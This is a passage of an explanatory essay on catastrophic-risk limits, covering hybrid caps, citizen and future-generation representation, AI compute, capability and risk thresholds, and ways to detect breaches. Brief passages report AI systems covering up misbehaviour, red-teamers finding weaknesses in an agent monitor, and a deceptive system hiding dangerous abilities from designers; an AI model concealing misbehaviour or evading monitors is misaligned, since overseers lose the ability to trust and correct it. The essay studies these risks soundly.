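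The limit is still useful because it marks even the best of the four options as unacceptable in the long run. People should therefore treat that option as temporary, keep looking for a better one, and plan how to get the risk back below 1%. Someone who only compared the options might accept 1.5% and consider the problem solved. The limit would have been most useful earlier, when keeping to it could have prevented the dilemma.

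### Weighing inside a hard cap

Hybrid rules try to keep the strengths of both fixed limits and weighing costs and benefits. *A Welfare Economic Approach to Planetary Boundaries* (Sureth, Kalkuhl and colleagues, 2023) proposes one for environmental limits. Johan Rockström, who led the original work on planetary boundaries, is a co-author.

Under their rule, economists first find the level of pollution with the highest net benefit, counting only the damage they can estimate. Scientists then identify the level above which a catastrophe has an unknown but more than negligible probability, and this level serves as the limit. If the economists' level is lower, society should keep pollution to that level, and the limit makes no difference. The rule therefore gives people a reason to reduce pollution even when it is already within the limit.

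If the economists' level is higher than the scientists' limit, society should normally stop at the limit and accept a loss. For example, if the economists' level would bring net benefits of £100 billion and the limit allows only £90 billion, precaution costs £10 billion. Sureth and colleagues point out that this calculation tends to overstate the cost, because the £100 billion does not account for damage that nobody could estimate. A known tipping point can require an even lower limit, since pollution that has passed it may keep rising even if people stop polluting.

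Society may exceed the limit if the cost of precaution is too high, much as under the safe minimum standard. Sureth and colleagues argue that economists can't determine when the cost is too high, because nobody can accurately measure what people would pay to avoid an unknown chance of catastrophe. They leave the decision to politics and admit that political decisions may be ad hoc and inconsistent over time.

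The hybrid therefore handles ordinary cases well, but goes back to weighing costs and benefits where keeping to the limit would do the most harm. In the aerosol example, it would also need a rule for when every option exceeds the cap, such as taking the option with the lowest risk and returning below the cap by a fixed date. Any such exception is open to abuse, since a government or company that wants to exceed the limit can declare an emergency. Cremer and Kemp cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where governments used more emergency powers, even after allowing for the severity of the disaster. With a hard cap, someone other than the risk-taker needs to decide when the exception applies.

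### Who may draw the line

Cremer and Kemp argue that citizens should judge which catastrophic risks are worth taking. The people who study these risks are mostly at a few elite universities, and billionaires fund much of their work. Many of the best-known texts also combine three uncommon beliefs: that the total amount of wellbeing in the universe is what matters, that the far future outweighs the present, and that humanity should develop into something beyond human. Someone with those beliefs may accept dangers that most people would reject on the way to a technological future.

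Cremer and Kemp give three reasons for democratic judgement. The future of humanity is a shared project, so excluding anyone's view of it requires compelling grounds. Diverse groups also make better decisions, and voters, who would suffer the consequences of extreme measures, can block them. They want policies to go first to deliberative assemblies, in which ordinary citizens study a question together, and then to a wider vote.

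The evidence for these reasons is uneven. Democracies have a good record of preventing famines, and citizens' assemblies on climate change have recommended far-reaching measures. The claim about better decisions rests partly on a model by Lu Hong and Scott Page in which a diverse group of problem-solvers outperforms a group of the best individual problem-solvers. But everyone in that model can recognise a better answer when someone finds it, whereas with extinction risk nobody can check the answer in time.

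One argument for relying on experts is that the public may not distinguish between small probabilities. Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, reports that when a danger arouses strong emotions, people's concern hardly changes even if the probability varies greatly. He draws on experiments with electric shocks and arsenic, and on the public reaction to abandoned waste dumps. Proposed limits on extinction risk range from 1 in 100 million a year to less than 1 in a billion billion, and a person who reacts only to the thought of extinction may find all of them equally alarming.

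Experts have also judged risks badly. Arthur Compton's figure of three in a million was invented, and the first safety review of the Brookhaven collider was more reassuring than its figures justified. Cremer and Kemp also note that critics usually complain that the public is too cautious, as with nuclear power and genetically modified crops. Too much caution is less worrying in someone guarding against extinction than in someone deciding whether to build a power station.

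It seems sensible to have experts estimate the risk and citizens decide how much of it to accept. The two jobs are hard to keep apart when an estimate is a personal judgement, so experts would have to state their assumptions and let people with different values challenge them. Experts could also express the risk as expected deaths, because an assembly may find it easier to discuss 80 expected deaths a year than an annual extinction probability of 1 in 100 million. Doing so, however, assumes that the badness of extinction is proportional to the number of deaths.

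No existing assembly includes everyone at risk. If citizens in one country vote to accept a 1% chance of a worldwide catastrophe, they accept it for every other country too. Poorer countries might want a looser limit if the technology promised growth, as in Jones's model, or a stricter one if they expected the gains to go elsewhere.

### Speaking for people who do not exist yet

Voters' interest in their own survival doesn't protect future generations from dangers that develop over centuries. Some governments have appointed commissioners for future generations, but these commissioners have little power to protect them. The Welsh commissioner, in place since 2016, can review public bodies and make recommendations but can't veto their decisions. Hungary created a parliamentary commissioner with a similar purpose in 2008 and merged the office into that of its general ombudsman a few years later.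 An office that an ordinary majority can abolish gives little protection to a limit that should last for centuries.

Another method is to ask living people to play the role of future people. In the Japanese town of Yahaba, organisers of a planning exercise in 2015 asked some residents to speak as though they were living in 2060. A citizens' assembly on catastrophic risk could reserve some seats for members who would do the same. These members would still be guessing what future people will want, and their guesses would become less reliable the further ahead they looked.

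That uncertainty is a reason to give such representatives a narrow job. Cremer and Kemp observe that people with very different values can agree that extinction would be bad, even when they disagree deeply about what kind of future humanity should have. A representative who could only delay projects that might end humanity would need to assume very little about what future people will want, but one who could also promote or forbid space settlement would be imposing a present-day vision on them.

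Giving more weight to the future doesn't always lead to a stricter limit. When Jones lowers the discount rate in the model, with γ at 2 and AI bringing unlimited wealth, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because everyone in the long future would live longer too. In a simpler example from the same paper, with a fixed number of births a year and no discounting, a utilitarian would accept up to a 50% chance of extinction if AI doubled the length of every life. A representative of future people would have to decide whether doubling the lifespans of those who are born makes up for a 50% chance that none of them will be born.

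## Four kinds of limit for advanced AI

A limit for advanced AI has to be something a developer can check before training or releasing a model. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks from their models "would be deemed intolerable" unless the companies took adequate precautions. They could define them by a model's abilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use the model. Developers, governments and researchers have since used or proposed four main kinds of limit.

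### What each limit measures

Suppose a government worries about criminals using AI to break into computer networks. A risk threshold would cap the probability of a given amount of harm. For example, a new model might be allowed to add no more than 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a cyberattack that costs $10 billion. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which the developer needs certain safeguards. If a model can break into a typical company's network by itself, for example, the developer may have to check users' identities. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a model gets extra testing or oversight. A red line prohibits an ability or an act regardless of the safeguards in place.

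| Limit | Closeness to harm | Ease of measurement | How quickly it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Distant | Easy for the developer, harder for outsiders | Quickly, as training becomes more efficient |
| Capability threshold | Closer, but leaves out attackers and defences | Possible with tests, which can miss abilities | As attackers and defences change |
| Risk threshold | Direct | Very hard | Slowly, but each new model needs a new estimate |
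| Red line | Depends on what it rules out | Clear after a forbidden act, often unclear before | Slowly |

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) treats computation as a rough stand-in for capability, and capability as a better but still imperfect stand-in for risk. A model that helps chemists design drugs might also help terrorists design toxins. How dangerous that is depends partly on how many people want to misuse the model and how well society can defend itself. Koessler and colleagues would therefore use a compute threshold to pick out models that need a closer look, and a capability threshold to trigger extra safeguards. A risk threshold would be the ideal trigger, but estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable.

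Red lines can be hard to apply. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) lists five that Western and Chinese scientists proposed in March 2024. No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, seek undue power, substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks by itself, or consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could do any of these things. The line on weapons depends on what counts as substantial help. Breaches of the line on deception could be hard to detect, because a system that can consistently mislead its designers may also be able to hide that ability.

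### Models that a compute threshold misses

A developer can count the arithmetic operations used to train a model, and can predict the number before training starts. The EU's AI Act classes a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A US executive order, since rescinded, required developers to report models above 10²⁶.

Outsiders often have to estimate the figure. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* explains that when a developer doesn't report it, researchers can work it out from the hardware and how long it ran. For example, 20,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% of capacity for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), perform

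20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 7 × 10²⁵

operations. If the chips actually ran at 60% of capacity, the total would be just over 10²⁶. A fairly modest error can therefore decide whether a model seems to cross the threshold. About half of the notable models in the database have no figure at all, including many of the newest leading ones.

Even an exact count of the computation used in training can be a poor guide to a model's capabilities. In December 2026 Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the company had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations each to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports this and his explanation that many recent gains came from better algorithms rather than more computation. Our World in Data's highest estimate for any model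 is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

The statement covers most but not all Claude models. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) started a discussion in which another participant pointed out that the company's largest models may still have used more than 10²⁶ operations. Even so, a threshold that misses some frontier models is a poor filter. backslashN thought the news was bad for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring computation, because developers could train dangerous models on clusters too small to monitor.

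A fixed compute threshold goes out of date in two ways at once. Suppose that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. A model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need only 10²⁵ after

log 10 / log 3 ≈ 2.1 years,

so the threshold would soon miss abilities that it once caught. Meanwhile, the computation that developers use for notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. At that rate, a typical model goes from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations in about 19 months, and the threshold catches more and more models that are no longer exceptional.

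Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. That makes the proposal more credible, since companies rarely ask for rules that burden them most. But at the invented rate above, a tenfold reduction would offset only about two years of progress.

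Some dangerous systems need far less computation than any of these thresholds. In 2022, researchers adapted a small drug-discovery model to look for poisons, and it generated 40,000 toxic molecules in under six hours. It predicted that some would be more toxic than known chemical weapons. A rule based on computation would not have covered this model, although the result doesn't mean that anyone could make the molecules.

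A newer proposal would limit how well a model predicts text. Developers first train a model to predict unseen text, and call its average error the pretraining loss. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on this measure. Developers would cross each limit only after reaching a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Unlike a count of operations, pretraining loss can account for some improvements in algorithms.

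But it leaves out the second stage of training, in which developers reward a model for good answers. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) credits this stage with teaching models to solve science problems and write code. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities, which shows how much the second stage can matter. A limit on pretraining alone would give companies a reason to put more effort into the second stage.

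The loss can also fall much faster than people expect when they set a limit. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A limit 0.1 below the current level would take four and a half years to reach at the old rate, but less than eight months at the new one.

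Developers could also game the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable but predict ordinary text badly, so it could appear to be within the limit. They still think the proposal would be good as part of a larger scheme, though not as good as other ways of slowing development.

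### Testing for a capability

Capability thresholds avoid some of these problems because developers test what the finished model can do. A benchmark, a standard set of questions, gives a quick and cheap first result. Experts can then spend days trying to get dangerous help from the model. In an uplift study, researchers give some people the model and others only ordinary sources such as the internet, and compare how well the two groups do.

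A test can more easily show that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, no model could complete it until the testers allowed at least 30 million tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. With a smaller allowance, a model that could complete the attack would have appeared to fall short of the threshold.

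The same ability can also become more or less dangerous. A threshold based on the software flaws a model can exploit may become too strict if companies fix those flaws, or too loose if many more criminals gain access to the model. A capability threshold therefore needs an explanation of how the ability would lead to harm, and a risk threshold can help supply one.

### From a cap on risk to a required safeguard

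Koessler and colleagues describe two uses of a risk threshold. In the direct use, which is more common in other industries, a company estimates the risk of an activity and compares it with the threshold. If the risk is too high, the company adds safety measures and estimates it again.

In the indirect use, the risk threshold helps to set capability thresholds. A regulator or company decides how much risk is acceptable and then builds a risk model, which describes how an ability could lead to harm step by step. It uses the model to work out the level of ability at which the risk would become too high, and the safeguards that would reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Koessler and colleagues compare this to the way American nuclear regulators use safety goals to decide which new requirements plants need.

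Here is an invented example. Suppose a regulator decides that a new model may raise the yearly probability of a cyberattack costing at least $10 billion by no more than 0.1 percentage points. Each year, 500 criminal groups try to break into a large network. Without the model, each has a 1% chance of getting in, and 1 break-in in 1,000 spreads far enough to cost $10 billion. The yearly probability of such a loss is then about

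500 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.005, or 0.5%.

The table shows how that figure might change if every group could use the model without restrictions.

| What the model can do | Each group's chance of breaking in | Yearly probability of a $10 billion loss | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new model | 1% | 0.5% | None |
| Write convincing fraudulent emails | 1.1% | 0.55% | 0.05 points |
| Exploit known software flaws without expert help | 1.5% | 0.75% | 0.25 points |
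| Carry out a whole network attack by itself | 3% | 1.5% | 1 point |

Fraudulent emails stay within the cap, but exploiting known flaws exceeds it, so the regulator would put the capability threshold there. The required safeguard follows from the same figures. If the developer prevents a share s of the groups from getting useful help, the model that exploits known flaws adds

(1 − s) × 0.25 percentage points.

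This is within the cap if s is at least 60%. For a model that can carry out a whole attack, s must be at least 90%.

The developer could now follow a rule that doesn't mention probability. If a model can exploit known software flaws in tests without expert help, the developer may release it only with identity checks and monitoring that stop at least 60% of criminal groups. Engineers can test for the ability and hire people to try to get past the safeguards.

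The rule is only as reliable as its assumptions, and an error of about a factor of three in one number would move the threshold up or down a whole level. If 1 break-in in 300 led to a $10 billion loss, instead of 1 in 1,000, even the fraudulent emails would add about 0.17 percentage points and exceed the cap. If the figure were 1 in 3,000, exploiting known flaws would add only 0.08 points and need no safeguard.

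The regulator also has to decide what the cap covers. Koessler and colleagues recommend measuring the added risk in absolute terms when AI makes an existing danger worse. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks, for example, would kill far more people than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. The added risk also depends on the baseline. If a competitor has already released a model that exploits known flaws, a second such model may add very little. If both companies reason this way before release, each can excuse its own recklessness by pointing to the release it expects from the other. Added risks also accumulate, as with the fifty nuclear plants that each meet their own limit. Five companies that each keep to this cap could together double the original risk.

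A cap on one kind of harm should be stricter than a cap on several combined. American rules for rocket launches used to limit the expected number of casualties from debris, toxic gas and blast to 30 in a million each. Regulators replaced these limits with a combined one of 1 in 10,000, which is close to the sum of the three. The period a limit covers also matters. Twelve months suits a company's business cycle, but a group using AI to develop a biological weapon might need several years, so a one-year estimate would miss its attack.

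### Informing a decision or determining it

Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions about AI but not yet to determine them, mainly because risk estimates are unreliable when there are few past incidents and researchers understand AI systems poorly. The relevant knowledge is also divided, because companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence about possible attackers.

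A strict rule would also reward low estimates. A company that wanted to release the model in the example could assume that 1 break-in in 3,000 causes a huge loss, and nobody could easily prove it wrong. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies ask separate outside experts about each step. An expert who estimates only how often break-ins spread may not know which answer would let the company release the model.

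In favour of risk thresholds, they argue that a company that sets its limit in advance can't see a risk estimate and then decide that the risk was acceptable all along. Risk thresholds also let a company compare different dangers in the same units. Its capability thresholds for hacking and biology might look equally cautious even though one permits ten times as many expected deaths, a difference that common units would expose. A cap on risk also leaves developers free to find cheaper or better safeguards, whereas a rule that names a particular safeguard may soon be obsolete.

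If a model exceeded a risk threshold that only informed decisions, the company might have to run more tests and tell its board or a regulator, either of which could have the power to stop the release. But Koessler and colleagues would let a company keep a capability threshold even when estimates suggest that it allows too much risk, if the ability is very beneficial or there is good reason to distrust the estimates. A company under commercial pressure will often find such a reason. Their approach is sensible as long as a factor-of-three error can move the threshold a whole level, but it works as a limit only if something else, such as a capability threshold, is binding.

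### A survey of 166 experts

Schuett and colleagues asked experts about thresholds in September and October 2024 and published the results in August 2025. They invited 379 people from government, business, universities and civil society, and 166 took part. The participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree), although not everyone rated every statement.

| Statement | Average rating |
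|---|---|
| People outside the company should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| A company should examine a system further if it exceeds a risk threshold | 1.49 |
| Risk thresholds should inform decisions about release | 1.22 |
| Panels of different stakeholders should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Some thresholds should use training computation | 0.28 |
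| Exceeding a risk threshold should lead to a strict decision, such as no release | 0.00 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| There should be a single risk threshold for unacceptable risk | −0.67 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

Although the experts rejected a single risk threshold, they supported a scheme like HSE's three bands, with a threshold for unacceptable risk (1.25), a lower one for broadly acceptable risk (0.91) and the ALARP duty in between (0.90). Yet the statement that there should be two tiers of risk thresholds scored only 0.02, perhaps partly because the experts wanted separate thresholds for different harms, such as deaths and economic damage (1.22).

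The results fit Koessler and colleagues' position closely but are not fully independent support for it. Jonas Schuett helped write both papers, and the survey took several of its definitions from the earlier one. The researchers also didn't ask whether thresholds were a good idea, and they acknowledge that their questions may have suggested that thresholds were.

Respondents from the private sector were less enthusiastic than others about several proposals. They tended to disagree that compute thresholds should identify models for further scrutiny (−0.17), while other respondents tended to agree (0.79). They were neutral on whether capability thresholds should follow from risk thresholds (−0.08, against 0.70 for the others). They made up only about a fifth of respondents, so these averages are rough. Still, the companies that would have to make the calculation in the cybercrime example may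 be the least convinced that it is worthwhile.

### Margins of safety and intolerable risk

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, by Raman, Madkour and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley (2025), gives the most detailed recommendations on where to set the limits. It covers eight kinds of risk: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human oversight, manipulation, deception, toxic content, discrimination and economic disruption. It recommends setting "good, not perfect" thresholds now, on the cautious side, rather than exact ones after the harm has happened.

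They first recommend a margin of safety. If the worst outcome is a system that copies itself beyond anyone's control, the threshold should come several levels of ability earlier. For weapons, they suggest a threshold about halfway to the ability of a human expert, especially when a developer plans to publish the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), because anyone can then modify the model and the developer can't withdraw it.

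They also recommend that some thresholds ignore a model's built-in safeguards, because users can often get around them with clever prompts or remove them with further training. In the cybercrime example, a developer that publishes the weights could not credibly promise to stop 60% of criminal groups. The model that exploits known flaws would therefore exceed the cap, whatever safeguards it had on release.

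Tests have a margin of error as well. Suppose an uplift study finds that a model raises people's success rate at a dangerous task by 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1 to 11 points, and the threshold is 10 points. The estimate is below the threshold, but the upper end of the interval is above it. Raman and colleagues would treat this as a reason to run a larger study before concluding that the model is within the limit.

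They define an intolerable increase in risk relative to a base case, usually what people could do with an internet search or a technical manual. For weapons of mass destruction, a model crosses the threshold if it is "substantially more useful" than such sources. Comparing each model only with the previous one would be dangerous, because small increases add up. If every release is allowed to be 10% more useful to an attacker than the last, the tenth will be about 2.6 times as useful as the base case.

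Raman and colleagues use "substantial" to mean larger than just detectable. They would treat small effects as a warning and a reason to look further, because they don't want to punish developers for running tests sensitive enough to find them. The distinction is sensible, but one company could call a 20% increase substantial while another waited for 100%. Several of their suggested thresholds still contain an x or a y instead of a number.

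Raman and colleagues disagree with Koessler and colleagues about how much probability should matter. Raman's group accepts that a novice with expert knowledge of weapons might be a tolerable risk if the novice had almost no chance of getting the materials. But because nobody can estimate that chance reliably, they set the threshold at the knowledge itself. Koessler and colleagues warn that ignoring likelihood can make capability thresholds too restrictive. Which approach is better depends on the consequences of a mistake. A needless restriction on chemistry help delays some research, but the developer can lift it later, whereas nobody can reverse a successful attack.

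They disagree less about benefits than they seem to. Raman and colleagues call intolerable risks absolute, meaning that no benefit can justify them, and would weigh benefits only for lesser risks. Koessler and colleagues reply, in effect, that people must consider benefits when deciding where the intolerable level begins. Once the limit is set, a company shouldn't be able to reconsider it whenever it has a profitable model to release.

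### Stated risk tolerance in company policies

AI companies mostly publish capability thresholds. In 2024 Koessler and colleagues found that companies did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. The closest example was Google's promise to proceed only where it believed the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks", which Koessler and colleagues called a very vague risk threshold.

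A later assessment, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), compares the companies' policies with standards adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. One criterion is whether a company clearly states its risk tolerance, the maximum risk it is willing to accept, for every kind of risk it covers. A company can meet this criterion in words, without giving a probability. The policies scored low overall. Six companies, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not published a policy, although they had promised to.

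The assessment attributes the low scores to the field's youth, since other industries had decades to develop their practices. That is fair, but a company doesn't need decades of experience to write down how much risk it would accept. Without such a statement, outsiders can't tell whether its capability thresholds reflect a 1 in 100 or a 1 in a million chance of disaster.

OpenAI's April 2025 policy gives half of a numerical limit. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but sets no maximum probability for such an event. On an F-N curve, this would fix the number of deaths but not the frequency. Anthropic released a new version of its policy in February 2026, after the assessment had closed.

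### Borrowing figures from aviation and nuclear power

A company or regulator could fill in the missing probability by copying one from an older industry, as regulators often do. Many industries use the same limit of 1 in a million a year for one person's risk of death, and Koessler and colleagues think regulators may simply have copied it from one another.

Borrowing limits from other industries has advantages. The figures have been through public inquiries and years of use, and no AI company chose them to suit its own product. Anyone who wants a looser limit also has to explain why AI should have one. Experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues moderately supported basing risk thresholds on those of other safety-critical industries (0.61), about as much as they supported basing them on expert opinion (0.63) or cost-benefit analysis (0.59).

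However, they agreed more strongly that such thresholds might not apply to AI (0.82). One difficulty is choosing which industry to copy. Koessler and colleagues cite a review in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from 1 in a million, in British rules on transporting dangerous substances, to 1 in 100 billion, in Swiss rules on fixed installations and tunnels. A company could pick a limit 100,000 times looser than another and still claim to follow an established standard.

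The units don't carry over easily either. Aviation rules allow each type of catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight-hours. A million copies of an AI model running all year would accumulate about 8.8 billion hours, so applying the same limit to each hour that a copy runs would allow almost nine catastrophes a year. A nuclear limit applies to one plant for one year, but it isn't obvious whether the equivalent of a plant in AI is a model, a company or a data centre.

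The older limits also reflect the benefits of each industry. Maritime regulators used airlines' revenue to estimate how much benefit aviation provides for each death it risks, then applied the same ratio to shipping. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because revenue leaves out much of the value of a scientific discovery. Revenue would also leave out many of the harms, such as a hospital's losses when criminals attack it with an AI model's help.

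An AI regulator could borrow these industries' methods more easily than their numerical limits. It could trace the steps from a cause to an accident, as nuclear engineers do, and require stronger evidence as the possible harm grows, but it would still have to choose the acceptable probability itself. In the cybercrime example, aviation and nuclear power offer no reason to set the cap at 0.1 percentage points rather than 0.01.

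## Finding out whether a limit has been crossed

British regulators can compare their limit on construction workers' risk of death with the number who die at work each year. No such count exists for global catastrophes, because the limit is meant to ensure that one never happens, so people have to judge from indirect evidence whether the risk is too high.

### What a safe record can prove

If a catastrophe has a probability p each year, the chance of n years without one is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. Statisticians usually reject a value of p if it would have made the safe record less than 5% likely. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, the highest value they can't reject is

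p ≈ 3 / n.

Modern humans have survived for about 200,000 years, so the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes is probably below 3 / 200,000, or 1.5 in 100,000. Like the collider bounds, this is an upper bound, and the true chance may be far lower.

The bound applies only to dangers that have existed at about the same level for the whole period, such as asteroids. It does not apply to nuclear weapons, and the 81 years since 1945 without a nuclear war are consistent with a yearly risk of up to 3.6%. For a technology only four years old, the exact formula gives a yearly risk of up to 53%.

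A safe record also could not confirm the proposed limits on extinction risk. Confirming even the loosest yearly limit, Stuart Russell's 1 in 100 million, would take 300 million years without an extinction.

Humanity's survival for 200,000 years may be weaker evidence of low extinction risk than it seems. People can only observe a history in which humanity survived, whether the risk was low or they were lucky. Evidence that doesn't depend on human survival, such as the craters on the Moon, is therefore a useful check on estimates of natural risks.

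Researchers can also count smaller disasters and extrapolate to larger ones. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2024), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 estimates for 13 kinds of hazard. They found that researchers had assumed a power-law curve for deaths from bioterrorism and an exponential curve for deaths from influenza.

The estimated risk of the deadliest outbreaks depends heavily on the choice of curve. Suppose that outbreaks with at least a million deaths happen once every 20 years. Under a power law in which outbreaks ten times as deadly are ten times as rare, one with at least a billion deaths happens once every 20,000 years. Under an exponential curve in which outbreaks with at least a million deaths kill 11 million people on average, it practically never happens. The record of smaller outbreaks may be too short to show which curve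 is right, the same difficulty that Weitzman found with extreme warming.

### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

A calculation can arrive at probabilities that no record could confirm, as the collider physicists' calculations did. But Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the improbable*, point out that an expert who calculates a probability is really giving the chance of the event if the argument is sound. The underlying theory may be wrong, the model may not fit the problem, or someone may have made a mistake in the arithmetic. The full probability is

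P(catastrophe) = P(sound) × P(catastrophe if sound) + P(flawed) × P(catastrophe if flawed).

Suppose that engineers calculate a risk of one in a billion. There is a one in a thousand chance that their argument has a serious flaw, and if it does, the risk is one in a thousand. The total is

0.999 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 10⁻⁶,

or about one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure. If the engineers refined their calculation until it gave one in a trillion, the total would still be about one in a million.

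Allowing for mistakes nearly always raises the estimate of a very small risk. If the estimate is one in a billion, a mistake could mean that the true risk is lower, which hardly changes the estimate, or that it is many thousands of times higher.

The numbers that go into the formula must be estimated separately, and the risk if the argument is flawed is especially hard to estimate. A bridge may stand even if the proof that it is safe contains a mistake. If the risk given a flawed argument were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total would be only about two in a billion. The formula is most useful for showing where more work would help. In the example, the engineers should stop refining the calculation and look for a second argument that relies on different theory. If the second argument is equally reliable and its flaws are independent of the first's, the total falls to about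 two in a billion. If 1% of the flaws affect both arguments, the total is about 12 in a billion.

The chance that a safety argument is flawed is a serious problem for the strictest limits. If an activity would carry a one in a thousand risk when its safety argument is flawed, showing that it meets Kent's limit of 10⁻¹⁵ a year would require an argument with less than a one in a trillion chance of being flawed, and hardly any human reasoning is that reliable.

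### Substitutes for counting

People who can't count catastrophes can watch for signs of danger in several other ways.

| Method | What it can detect | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Measured control variable | A slow rise in a physical pressure | Gives little warning of sudden events |
| Model of a causal chain | The steps that contribute most to the risk | Leaves out routes to disaster that nobody listed |
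| Structured expert judgement | Knowledge that specialists have not published | Experts can share the same mistake |
| Forecasting | Changes expected in the next few months or years | Forecasters get no practice on events that have never happened |
| AI capability test | A dangerous ability before anyone misuses it | Can miss an ability, or become too easy to tell strong models apart |
| Incident reports | Real failures, including ones nobody predicted | Come after the failure, and only if someone notices and reports it |

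Control variables are the most reliable of these where they exist. Instruments measure carbon dioxide very accurately, for example, so almost all the uncertainty is about how dangerous a given concentration is.

Models of causal chains come from nuclear engineering. A fault tree starts with an accident and works back through the combinations of failures that could cause it, while an event tree starts with one failure and works forward. American regulators first used both on a large scale in a 1975 study of reactor safety. These methods assume that engineers can list the possible failures in advance. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* says this assumption is a poor fit for language models, which people use for almost anything and which can fail in ways that hide the error. Most organisations also do not systematically list how people might misuse their systems, according to Ziosi, Plueckebaum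 and colleagues (2026) in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*.

Many of the probabilities in a causal model have to come from experts. In the Delphi technique, each expert gives an estimate privately, sees a summary of the others' answers and reasons, and then revises. This makes it harder for one confident person to sway the group. Beard and colleagues want researchers to use such structured methods more often. They found that researchers often repeat poorly made estimates even when better ones exist.

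Estimates of the risk differ widely. The doomsday argument is a family of calculations of how long humanity will last, based on the present generation's place in history. Beard and colleagues cite one version that gives less than a 2.5% chance of extinction within 5,100 years, and another that gives 20% within a century. Spread evenly over the period, the first is about 0.05% a century, 400 times lower than the second. A limit of 1% a century would fall between them, so whether humanity was within the limit would depend on which calculation was used.

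Experts on a single hazard disagree too. Ord estimates the existential risk from AI at 10% over a century, while Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance that AI causes extinction at more than 10% within a decade. With so little evidence, an estimate depends heavily on what the expert already believed.

Forecasters can improve by checking their predictions against events, but AI progress has been hard to predict even a few months ahead. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, measures a model's time horizon, which is the time a human expert would need for software tasks that the model completes about half the time. In January 2026, when the best model had a time horizon of about 5 hours, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. A model released soon afterwards reached about 12 hours, and by March Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated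 AI capabilities (again)*, considered the forecast much too conservative.

The same result shows that a test can become too imprecise as models improve. The model could do nearly all of METR's tasks, so the 95% confidence interval for its time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If a government had set a limit of 24 hours, the test could not have shown whether the model was above it.

Incident reports can cover failures that nobody predicted, but only if someone notices them. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent three weeks trying to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR's *Updates* reported in October 2026 that they found several new weaknesses. METR also warned that month that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. If that becomes common, a fall in reported incidents could mean that the systems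 are behaving better or that they are hiding more of their misbehaviour.

### Margins and false alarms

All of these methods make errors, so a warning has to trigger somewhat below the limit. Suppose the limit on hacking ability is a score of 100, and repeated tests of the same model vary around its true score with a standard deviation of 10 points. The table shows the chance of a missed alarm for a model exactly at the limit, and of a false alarm for a safe model with a true score of 80.

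| Score that sets off the warning | Missed alarm | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 2% |
| 90 | 16% | 16% |
| 80 | 2% | 50% |

Without a margin, the test would miss half of the models at the limit. With a margin of 20 points, it would catch nearly all of them but also flag half of the safe models that have a true score of 80. If only one model in a hundred is dangerous and the others all have a true score of 80, about 98% of the warnings will be false. People who get that many false alarms tend to start ignoring the warnings.

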